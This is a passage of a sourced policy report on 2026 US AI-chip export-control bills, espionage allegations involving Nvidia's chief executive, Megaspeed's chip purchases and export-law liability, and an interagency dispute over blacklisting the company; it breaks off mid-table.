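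In other respects the sponsors were better placed than in 2025. Moolenaar, who had championed the GAIN AI Act in the House, led a select committee that investigates China policy but cannot send bills to the floor. In 2026 the chair of the committee responsible for export controls sponsored one of the chip bills himself and had moved all three through his committee. A strong conservative coalition also backed the bills. But large cloud companies had less reason to help than in 2025, because none of the three bills would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers as directly as the GAIN AI Act. Still, the AI OVERWATCH Act offered trusted American companies easier exports to other countries.

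The bills therefore had a real chance before the news about Huang broke, but the precedent and the White House's opposition made it more likely than not that at least some of them would be dropped from the final text. The Chip Security Act probably had the best prospects, because nobody had voted against it in committee and it left most of the important decisions to the Commerce Department. The MATCH Act had drawn the most votes against it, and allied governments were lobbying against it. The AI OVERWATCH Act had wide support in Congress, but it would take a decision away from the president, who wanted to keep it.

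The sponsors had little time to change those odds. Midterm elections were due on November 3, and any bill Congress had not passed by early January 2027 would expire with the old Congress.

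## The allegations against Huang, his resignation and his return

On October 29, 2026, five days before the midterm elections, The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a technology executive whom US authorities suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The two are not related. Alice Huang is a Chinese citizen and a former executive of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Over the next four weeks, Jensen Huang admitted to an affair, resigned and got his job back.

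### The reports of October 29 to November 6

The Times relied on unnamed US officials. According to the summary in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the government was surveilling Alice Huang as part of a chip smuggling investigation and learned how close she was to Nvidia's chief executive. US agencies normally hide the identity of an American who turns up in intercepted foreign communications, and officials who want the name must ask for it, a step known as unmasking. According to Mesa's *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized* (2026), the Times reported that officials made such a request and learned that the American was Jensen Huang.

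*Nvidia CEO under growing scrutiny amid reported ties to Chinese spy* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how other newspapers soon added to the story. On October 31, The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan all had reason to think Alice Huang might be a spy. On November 6, the Times and the Financial Times reported that Chinese intelligence had recruited her to spy on Huang, and the Financial Times described their relationship as romantic.

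The November 6 reports also gave more detail about her alleged task. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had overseen a classified memo about her that went to a small group of senior officials before President Donald Trump's visit to China in May. According to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, the memo said that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, had recruited her to learn about American AI chips and possibly to get Huang to push for China to receive Nvidia's most advanced processors.

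Press accounts became more confident between October 29 and November 6, but the public saw no more of the evidence. Some summaries stated as fact that she was a spy, although the Times had reported that intelligence officials believed she was.

The reports also conflict over when Trump found out. Mesa, citing the Times, says aides briefed him about a year earlier and the government took no action. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump knew about China spying on Nvidia before Beijing trip*, also citing the Times, dates the intelligence he received to May 2026. On November 9 Trump said he had learned of it "not too long ago" and had not heard about it during the trip, but he said someone might have mentioned it.

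### Huang's admission and the board's inquiry

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, initially called the meetings between the two "not unusual", since Huang speaks with thousands of executives a year.

On Sunday, November 8, Huang sent employees an email, which Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*. He admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and apologized, but did not name anyone. On the security concerns, he wrote only that he supported the board's investigation, would cooperate with it and was committed to "supporting America's national security". He did not say whether he had discussed Nvidia's products or US export policy with Alice Huang.

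*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits affair, board to launch investigation* (Mills, 2026) and other reports describe the email as an admission of a relationship with her. The published text does not go that far, but China Money Network reports that Huang had acknowledged to the company that she was the woman.

Huang's first known answer to the spying claim came through Trump, who spoke with him on November 9. Mesa reported that Trump said Huang claimed to have had "absolutely no idea" the woman was a spy. That answer, as Trump relayed it, did not deny that she was one. Huang has since disputed the espionage claim itself.

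Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on the day of the email. Nvidia said a committee of independent directors would oversee it with the help of outside lawyers. In the same statement, issued before the inquiry had made any findings, Nvidia said the board had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised, and that it had confidence in Huang. Two days later Nvidia announced that the independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

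The lawyers can presumably search Nvidia's emails, travel records and customer files, and interview its staff, but they are unlikely to see the intercepted communications. They might therefore be able to find out what Nvidia information Alice Huang received, but probably not whether she worked for the Chinese state.

### The resignation

Rizzo said on November 8 that Huang was committed to leading Nvidia "without interruption". The board accepted Huang's resignation three days later, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Nvidia announced the resignation on November 12 without giving a reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. The company began looking for a permanent successor.

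The resignation is weak evidence that the board had found a security problem. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) notes that the press was by then also reporting on other aspects of Huang's private life. Any of this could have made his position difficult.

On November 17 Nvidia set up a permanent board committee on national security and export controls, chaired by the director Suzanne Nora Johnson. The company's national security and trade compliance teams would report directly to the committee, and to Kress on daily operations. Jones also said that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, as *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) recalled.

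### The return and Trump's claim of credit

On Sunday, November 22, Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang. The next morning Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to do so. He returned as president, chief executive and a director 11 days after the company announced his departure.

The board gave two main reasons. After several meetings with Huang, it was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". Input "from senior levels of the United States government" had also made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia did not identify the officials or say what they had told the board.

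Citing the attorney general, Trump said that Huang's return was not a security risk and that the government had no evidence of Huang breaking the law, Orton reported. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Schumer puts Nvidia, Trump on notice after Huang reinstatement* that Trump said in a television interview that his "intervention was very important". Moments before the announcement, he had told a PBS reporter by phone that Huang was "back where he should be".

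The sequence of events supports Trump's claim to credit, though he had an interest in making it. The board reversed its position within a week, a day after his public appeal, and relied on his administration's judgment about security. The board also faced pressure from investors. Different reports cited in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation* (2026) put the fall in Nvidia's shares after Huang's admission at between 3% and 6%. The shares surged when he returned, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia stock surges after Jensen Huang reinstated as CEO* (2026). Aya Ibrahim, a former State Department adviser now at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Walker and Lotz that she suspected the earlier market drop had driven the decision.

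The board's own investigators were still working when it decided that Huang had been candid. Corporate governance experts and lawmakers objected that it had acted before enough was known, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang heads to Congress as spy scandal raises security questions* (2026). Nvidia said that the investigation would continue to its conclusion, but any critical finding would now embarrass the directors as well as Huang. The company also began searching for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee and so have some independence from the chief executive.

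### How well supported the claims are

| Basis | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed by Huang or Nvidia | Huang had an affair, though he did not publicly name the woman. He had met Alice Huang. The board is investigating whether foreign intelligence targeted him. |
| Stated by named officials or ministries | Trump said the FBI was looking into the matter "in terms of something else", and that the attorney general had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said it had not investigated Alice Huang over alleged ties to China. |
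| Attributed to unnamed US officials | Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang. She passed information to Beijing. Trump received a briefing about a year before the reports. |
| Denied | Huang denies knowing of any spying and disputes the espionage claim. Nvidia denies that customers ask it to lobby Washington on China policy. China denies using Alice Huang to spy on him. |

The central claim, that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, is based on unnamed officials' descriptions of classified material. Several newspapers reported it, so it is less likely that one reporter misunderstood a source, but their sources may all have been describing the same intelligence. No US intelligence official appears to have publicly confirmed the claim in November. China's government called the allegations "baseless vilification and smearing".

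The Singaporean ministry said what it had not investigated, so its statement does not clear her. The statement is compatible both with The Wall Street Journal's report that Singaporean authorities had suspicions and with there being nothing to find.

Shum (2026) offers another explanation in *Alice Huang*. Shum, who did business in China for more than two decades, suspects that she was mainly a commercial fixer and perhaps a "white glove", a Chinese term for someone who fronts for other people's business interests. He points to corporate records and court judgments that connect her to earlier deals involving intermediaries and layers of ownership. A fixer trying to buy scarce chips would have had an obvious reason to get close to Huang, even without instructions from Beijing. But an intelligence service could also recruit a fixer, and corporate records would be unlikely to show it.

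### Charges, secrets and chips

The November reports mention no criminal charge against either of them. Shum noted on November 10 that nobody had established an espionage case against her in court. Trump's remark about the FBI did not make clear what the bureau was examining, and AsiaOne's *Trump's ties to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in the spotlight* (2026) reported that Huang himself faced an FBI probe. The attorney general reportedly saw no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that does not settle whether Alice Huang was a spy, because Jensen Huang could have been her target without breaking any law.

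Unnamed officials said she passed information to Beijing, but the published accounts do not establish what the information was, whether it was secret or whether it came from Huang. A large customer would learn a good deal about Nvidia's prices, delivery dates and upcoming products through ordinary business, and some of that would interest Chinese officials even if none of it was classified.

The reports also do not show that chips reached China because of the relationship. Megaspeed began buying from Nvidia in 2024, around the time the two Huangs were photographed together in Taipei, according to TechSpot. The timing gives investigators a reason to ask whether he helped the company get chips, but it does not show that he did. Nvidia says that investigators examined and "debunked" the claim that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

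Alice Huang does not appear to have responded publicly. Megaspeed said on November 15 that she had left the company in August 2025 and no longer had any role there. It would not discuss the spying claim or her private life, 박 (2026) reported in *메가스피드 "앨리스 황과 현재 무관…우린 합법 사업 하고 있어*, relaying an Associated Press report. Singapore says she played down her role at the company, Constantin (2026) reported in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*.

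### What an intelligence service could want from Huang

The chief executive of a chip company can reveal which products are coming, how many chips a supplier can make, which customers will get them first and what officials are saying about the next export rule. Huang also had regular access to the president. Engineers are a better source of technical secrets, because they have the detailed designs and a thief would usually need files rather than conversation.

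Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who now heads the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, thought influence was the more important goal. He told Mesa that targeting a company's top executives is "about politics", because they make authoritative recommendations to important people. An argument for selling chips to China would be more persuasive in Washington coming from Nvidia than from a Chinese diplomat. Mattis thought there had probably been a substantial effort to shape Huang's understanding in the hope of changing his recommendations, but he did not believe that Huang was a knowing agent even in the worst case.

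It would be hard to tell whether such an effort had worked. Nvidia already had a strong commercial reason to oppose the export controls, and it was designing chips for China that complied with them in 2022, two years before Megaspeed became a customer. Huang's lobbying for H200 sales would therefore be expected with or without Alice Huang. Evidence of influence would have to be more specific, such as a change in his position soon after a conversation with her, or an argument he had first heard from her.

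Rizzo argued that Beijing had promoted domestic chips and strictly limited imports of Nvidia's data center products, which would be odd if it had sent someone to get more of them. But the memo reportedly concerned Nvidia's most advanced processors, and Beijing restricted the weaker H20 and H200. China could reasonably want access to the best chips while discouraging its companies from depending on the weaker ones.

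### What duties apply to an executive outside government

Government employees and contractors with access to classified information must report close or intimate relationships with foreign citizens, and any contact with someone they suspect of working for foreign intelligence. It is unclear from the November reports whether Huang had a security clearance. If he did not, no general law required him to tell the government about the relationship, however important his company was to national security.

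Some other laws apply whether or not an executive has a clearance:

- Under the EAR, sharing controlled technical information with a Chinese citizen generally counts as an export to China. This includes telling her about it in conversation, even in California.
- The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal or pass on trade secrets with the intent or knowledge that this will benefit a foreign government.
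- The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department, with some exceptions.

None of these laws deals well with the kind of influence Mattis describes. An executive who comes to believe an argument because a friend keeps making it, and then repeats it to the president, has not exported technology or stolen a secret. He is probably not a foreign agent either if he doesn't know whom the friend works for.

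The government can also give the target of an intelligence operation a warning, which the FBI calls a defensive briefing. Officials may decide against this because a warning could expose their surveillance. Esposito (2026), in *Trump's Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot*, reported that Trump had withheld from Huang what intelligence officials had found. If nobody warned Huang, his claim that he had no idea is easier to believe.

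As a director and senior officer, Huang owed Nvidia a duty of loyalty, and people in those roles are normally expected to disclose a personal relationship that could affect their judgment about a customer. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that it had gone through six months of inspections and reviews, some of them by Nvidia. If the relationship overlapped with those reviews, Nvidia's staff were checking a company whose leader, Alice Huang, was close to their own chief executive. That would be a serious conflict of interest even if she had never had contact with Chinese intelligence.

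## What Nvidia was required to know about its customers

Export law required Nvidia to pay attention to who was buying its chips, whether or not its chief executive was close to one of the buyers. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Alice Huang used to run, was a very large buyer. The US government has investigated it since 2024 for possible export violations and put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. It is harder to say what Nvidia knew, or should have asked, while Megaspeed was buying.

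### Megaspeed's business

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed built data centers in the region and rented their computing power to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

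TechSpot reported that its rise surprised many people in the industry because it had no visible track record. Alice Huang belonged to a group of companies and investors around Shanghai and Zhejiang province that had moved from mobile games into data centers. The group had also invested in a cybersecurity subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a large Chinese maker of military technology.

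Megaspeed's 2024 financial statements list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Its Singapore office showed no signs of activity when reporters visited in October 2025. That is weak evidence of anything, since the company's machines were supposed to be in other countries and Alice Huang had reportedly left two months earlier.

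### What it ordered and for whom

Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The total overstates what Megaspeed spent on chips, because it includes loans, customer deposits, amendments and overlapping transactions. The largest hardware orders in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) went to Aivres Systems, a server maker in California:

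| Equipment | Price | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 249 modules with GB300 Blackwell chips (July 2025) | $804 million | $3.2 million |
| 2,362 servers with H100 chips | $578 million | $245,000 |
| 2,248 servers with H200 chips | $547 million | $243,000 |
| 1,088 servers with H100 chips | $265 million | $244,000 |
| 818 servers with H200 chips | about $199 million | $243,000 |

These prices suggest that each server holds eight chips and that each Blackwell module is a full rack of 72. If so, the five orders cover about 70,000 chips for $2.4 billion.

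Megaspeed's main recorded customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, under an agreement that runs to March 2028. Each deposit comes to more than $3.4 million per system, slightly above what Megaspeed agreed to pay Aivres for a Blackwell module. Apex may therefore have provided most of the money for the hardware in advance.

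Some of the orders also closely match Apex's contracts. One Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the larger H200 order. Another, for $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Dividing that capacity among 249 Blackwell modules gives exactly 180 petaflops each, the rated speed of a 72-chip Blackwell rack on 16-bit numbers. Megaspeed appears to have ordered at least these machines to serve Alibaba.

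Most of the planned sites were in Malaysia. The biggest lease, with YTL DC South, was for 96 megawatts over seven years at $897 million. Other projects were in Indonesia and Thailand, including 85 racks for a data center in Bangkok. A 72-chip Blackwell rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so the 249 modules would need about 35 megawatts before cooling. The YTL lease alone would have provided enough power. A company that only wanted to pass chips on to China would have had little reason to sign such a lease, although a smuggler could use a real data center as cover.

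Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had fulfilled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the licences that some of the deals may have needed. The records do not show any hardware reaching China.

### What the investigations have found

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and agents from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Officials have since argued over why the government did not stop the sales.

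On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain goods subject to American export controls. These seven need one for everything covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. A listing requires much less evidence than a conviction, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing by all legal means.

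Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country's investigations were continuing. China Money Network, citing another report, says the investigations concern corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. If Megaspeed lied to its suppliers, Nvidia would look more like a victim, unless it had reason to doubt what it was told. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the two countries stepped up their investigations in November and that a Chinese national was charged over 917 smuggled servers. It is unclear whether that case is linked to Megaspeed.

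Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, which is the most serious published claim about where chips ended up. BIS normally refuses licenses for Blackwell chips in China, so if the report is right, somebody probably diverted the chips. Investigators would still have to trace them back to a sale to learn whether they came through Megaspeed.

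Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. That is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's account, in which the BIS inspection led to a criminal investigation. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be most useful if the lawyers compared serial numbers with the suppliers' sales records, because a simple count could miss machines that had been removed and replaced.

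### When a seller "knows" something

Many of the duties in the EAR depend on what the seller knows. The regulations define knowledge of a circumstance to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that it exists or will occur. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning more.

A court could find that a seller knew its servers were going to China even if nobody had told the seller so. For example, a Malaysian company might order 500 servers from a salesperson in California, ask for Chinese power plugs, and want delivery to a freight company near the airport. The seller could not protect itself by telling staff not to ask where the servers were going.

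A seller that ran poor checks and honestly suspected nothing was negligent, but under this definition it did not necessarily know what a more careful company would have discovered. Much of the argument about Nvidia depends on this difference between negligence and knowledge.

### Red flags and the duty to ask

A red flag is any fact suggesting that a product may be headed for a forbidden user, use or country. Classic examples are a buyer who knows little about the product, refuses installation or pays cash for something expensive. Without a red flag, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says. Once there is one, BIS's know-your-customer guidance expects the seller to:

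1. Ask the customer about the final user, the use and the destination.
2. Check whether the answers explain the red flag.
3. Go ahead only if they do. Otherwise, refuse the sale or take the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application.

On May 13, 2025, BIS issued further guidance on AI chips. Its warning signs included customers who had not bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and data centers that could not show they had enough power, cooling and space. It advised sellers to check when a buyer was incorporated and whether its ultimate parent was in China. The guidance created no new offence, but it made it harder for a seller to say it had not recognized these signs. Megaspeed started buying in 2024, so some of its orders came before the guidance, but the $804 million Blackwell order came two months after it.

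The customer checks attached to H200 licences since January 2026 go further, because the applicant has to give BIS details of the buyer and certain remote users in advance, even when a Chinese company is buying only a few chips. Ordinary sales to Singapore or Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 needed no licence, so Nvidia did not have to submit similar details about Megaspeed, which bought thousands of servers.

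### Civil and criminal liability

A company that exports a chip without a required licence can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake, a rule known as strict liability. The maximum is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so illegally exporting the $547 million H200 order could cost the exporter up to about $1.1 billion. Penalties are usually far lower. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives without licences, which it had believed it did not need.

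The EAR also forbid anyone to sell, transfer, finance or service a controlled product knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Companies can face civil cases under this rule even if they did not export the product themselves.

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison for an individual and a $1 million fine per violation. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

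### Server makers between Nvidia and the user

Most customers receive Nvidia's data center chips inside servers built by another company. In the orders above, Nvidia's chips would have gone to Aivres, which would have sold the servers to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Aivres would normally be the exporter and would be strictly liable for a missing licence. Regulators could still pursue Nvidia, but they would generally have to show that it knew of the violation or helped cause it.

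A chipmaker has an incentive to learn little about a server maker's customers, because that makes it harder to prove what the chipmaker knew. The rule against wilful avoidance is partly meant to counter this, but investigators need evidence of a deliberate choice, such as an email telling staff to stop asking.

Aivres itself called for caution because it has ownership ties to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023 over concerns about support for China's military. At the time of the Megaspeed orders, a listing did not automatically cover separately incorporated affiliates, although BIS advised extra care with them. In December 2026, Nvidia told Reuters that it had no plans to sell to Aivres and was finishing its checks on the company.

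Nvidia put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed's subsidiary recorded its largest order with Aivres the next month. A "no sell" list does little if the customer can buy the same chips from a server maker. Nvidia may have blocked the order, or Aivres may already have had chips in stock. Records of Nvidia's deliveries to Aivres that summer would help show whether Nvidia supplied chips for the order after listing Megaspeed.

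### Renting chips abroad

Alibaba could legally rent chips abroad because BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not in itself an export. But in May 2025, BIS warned that selling chips to a cloud provider could need a licence if the seller knew that the provider would train AI models for a Chinese company and that the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

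As a subsidiary of a Chinese company, Apex needed a licence to receive advanced chips, even in Singapore. Its arrangement with Megaspeed was probably legal if Megaspeed owned the servers and sold Apex computing time, but probably required a licence if Megaspeed was in effect buying the servers for Apex.

The contracts show that Apex's deposits were large enough to pay for most of the hardware, which looks like a purchase. But the deposits were refundable, the agreement had an end date, and young cloud companies often rely on prepayments to buy chips they could not otherwise afford. Whether this was a purchase depends on unpublished terms, such as who controlled the servers and who would keep them after March 2028.

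In November 2026, BIS narrowed legal access to advanced computing abroad to stop users from getting around chip restrictions by renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) explains that chips now need a licence if they are going to an overseas data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). That total combines linked data centers and includes capacity that a Chinese company rents through a middleman. BIS exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media under certain conditions.

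The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or 95 servers. The $1.1 billion Apex agreement would be about 60 times over it:

44,820,000 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 717 million TPP

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Officials would now see an order like Megaspeed's before it shipped. But the change does not make a rental that was legal in 2025 a violation.

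### The red flags in Megaspeed's case

| Fact | Why a seller should ask questions | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and had no visible track record | Smugglers often use new companies | Many companies that rent out AI chips are new |
| Its founder's business group had Chinese investors and a link to the defense sector | The real owner or user could be Chinese | The licence rule depends on where a company and its parent are based, and not on its founder's nationality |
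| Alibaba's subsidiary paid very large deposits | Megaspeed could be buying on its behalf | Cloud customers often pay in advance |
| Megaspeed signed for 166 H800 units | Nvidia designed the H800 for China | Sellers had to find other buyers after BIS restricted it in 2023 |
| The main server supplier had ties to Inspur | Chips could reach a blacklisted company | Aivres is based in California, and the 2023 listing named Inspur |

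Nvidia could easily have found out about Megaspeed's age, lack of history and supplier. The deposits and the H800 contract appear in Megaspeed's internal records, which Nvidia may never have seen. If it didn't see them, they can't prove what it knew, though a company selling so many machines to its largest customer in the region would normally want to know who was going to pay for them.

The four-day approval looks bad because it left almost no time to examine a company that barely existed. But approved partners do not receive chips automatically, and Nvidia had until the first sales in 2024 to look further. The most important gap in the public record is what Nvidia asked during those months and what Megaspeed answered. The record also doesn't establish who ultimately owned Megaspeed, whether the servers are still where suppliers delivered them, or what Alibaba or anyone else used them for.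 Location verification could help show whether servers with newer chips have been moved, but it couldn't answer the other questions.

Nvidia's liability would depend on how any violation happened. If Nvidia itself exported chips to a company with a Chinese parent and had no licence, BIS could fine it without proving knowledge. If Megaspeed secretly moved lawfully purchased servers to China, Nvidia would normally be liable only if it knew this was likely, under the EAR's broad definition of knowledge. If Alibaba only rented the servers and nobody moved them, there may have been no violation.

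### The claim of wilful blindness

Critics suspect that Nvidia avoided looking closely at a profitable customer. Members of both parties want to know whether Nvidia complied with the export controls, according to The Business Times, and a shareholder has sued Huang and other officers and directors over statements about Megaspeed. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Quick approval and weak checks would not meet that test.

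Nvidia says its policy is to comply with export controls, "strictly following the Commerce Department and Treasury sanctions lists" and rules on prohibited users. It also says it is cooperating with Congress and has answered Washington's request for documents on Megaspeed. Following the lists answers only part of the criticism, because Megaspeed was not on the Entity List until November 2026. Before then, a company could have checked every name on the list and still ignored a red flag.

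Nvidia's better defense is its conduct in 2025. It inspected Megaspeed's sites, said it found no diversion, and stopped selling to the company about a month after Commerce asked for records. A seller trying to stay ignorant would be less likely to take either step. But both the inspections and the halt in sales came a year or more after Megaspeed began buying, and the halt followed a government request.

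Huang's relationship with Alice Huang could also matter legally. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its chief executive learns in the course of the job, even if its compliance staff never hear of it. If she told him that chips were going to China, Nvidia could have had the necessary knowledge however thorough its inspections were. No published evidence shows that she did.

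## The dispute over why the government did not stop the sales

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, but the US government did not restrict sales to the company until November 23, 2026. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the delay on the Commerce Department, which Howard Lutnick heads. Commerce says it found the problem and investigated it properly. Much of the reporting on the months in between comes from unnamed officials, and Bessent and Lutnick are old rivals.

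### What each side says on the record

Bessent told CNBC on November 13 that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted Megaspeed added to the Entity List. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Commerce has the pen" and that reporters would have to ask the department about its internal processes. *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also asked whether Nvidia had known its client and said that anyone at the company responsible for chips reaching China should answer for it.

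In *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, Catalini and Rugaber (2026) called Bessent's criticism an unusually public rebuke. They quoted him as saying that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not receive any Nvidia chips above the H100. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Bessent may have meant the Blackwell chips, which Megaspeed had also ordered.

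Commerce did not immediately respond to Bessent's remarks. Three days later, it and the US Department of Justice issued their joint statement, which credited the Megaspeed investigation to the "excellent work" of the Commerce Department under Lutnick. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reports but did not identify any. They also did not explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List 17 months after BIS inspected it.

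### Who warned Commerce

The clearest documented warning to Lutnick about Megaspeed came 13 months before the listing, in a letter from Republican Senator Tom Cotton dated October 13, 2025. Cotton described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company that he said the Chinese government owned. He was worried that Megaspeed was diverting American chips to China through shell companies and subsidiaries, and he asked Commerce to investigate (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). He apparently did not know that BIS had opened an investigation a year earlier.

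The other reported warnings come from unnamed sources. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers to act since the fall of 2025. Officials also repeatedly raised Megaspeed with BIS head Jeffrey Kessler in meetings of deputies from several departments. Kessler reportedly answered that the decision was up to the secretary. In May 2026 Lutnick received the classified memo that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had overseen, and one source said it outlined the problems with Megaspeed.

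The same article describes a meeting in the White House Situation Room on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. Bessent reportedly asked why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick reportedly replied that he did not know and would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said that the two secretaries "had no such conversation". Bessent would not discuss it, telling CNBC that officials do not repeat what they say in the Situation Room (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). He has now made the same complaint on television, so it matters less whether the exchange took place.

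Curi and Caputo's sources say that Lutnick held back because he feared a listing would escalate the trade war with China. Rogelberg cites a similar New York Times account of a $7 billion deal for the American company Oracle to lease chips to Tencent. When officials asked Oracle to cancel the deal, Kessler reportedly told them Lutnick was concerned that cancelling would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

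Some of these sources may have wanted to damage Lutnick. He and Bessent both sought the job of Treasury secretary after the 2024 election, and they later clashed over trade policy. But Bessent led the American side in trade talks with China in 2025 and had reason to avoid provoking Beijing, which makes his support for a listing somewhat more credible.

### Why Commerce stopped its own inquiry

Accounts differ on why Commerce's investigation of Megaspeed stalled in 2025. The Times reported that Kessler abruptly halted it after Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department, which fits the official account that the department took over the case.

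Both accounts could be true. Civil investigators often step back when prosecutors open a criminal case, so that two sets of interviews do not produce conflicting evidence, and Nvidia could have complained to Commerce in the same weeks. A letter to the administration published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) refers to correspondence in August 2025 between Kessler and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to a reported call from Teter to Kessler about Singapore's reported detention of a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's influence would look less important if the Justice Department made its request before August, but the date of the request is not public.

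However, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026 while the criminal investigation was still open, so it could presumably have listed the company earlier. Prosecutors may have asked BIS to wait, but neither the Commerce Department nor the Justice Department has said so.

### What BIS could have done

BIS had several ways to restrict Megaspeed without waiting for a conviction.

| Measure | Who decides | What it would have done |
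|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Required every supplier to get a licence, with a presumption of denial |
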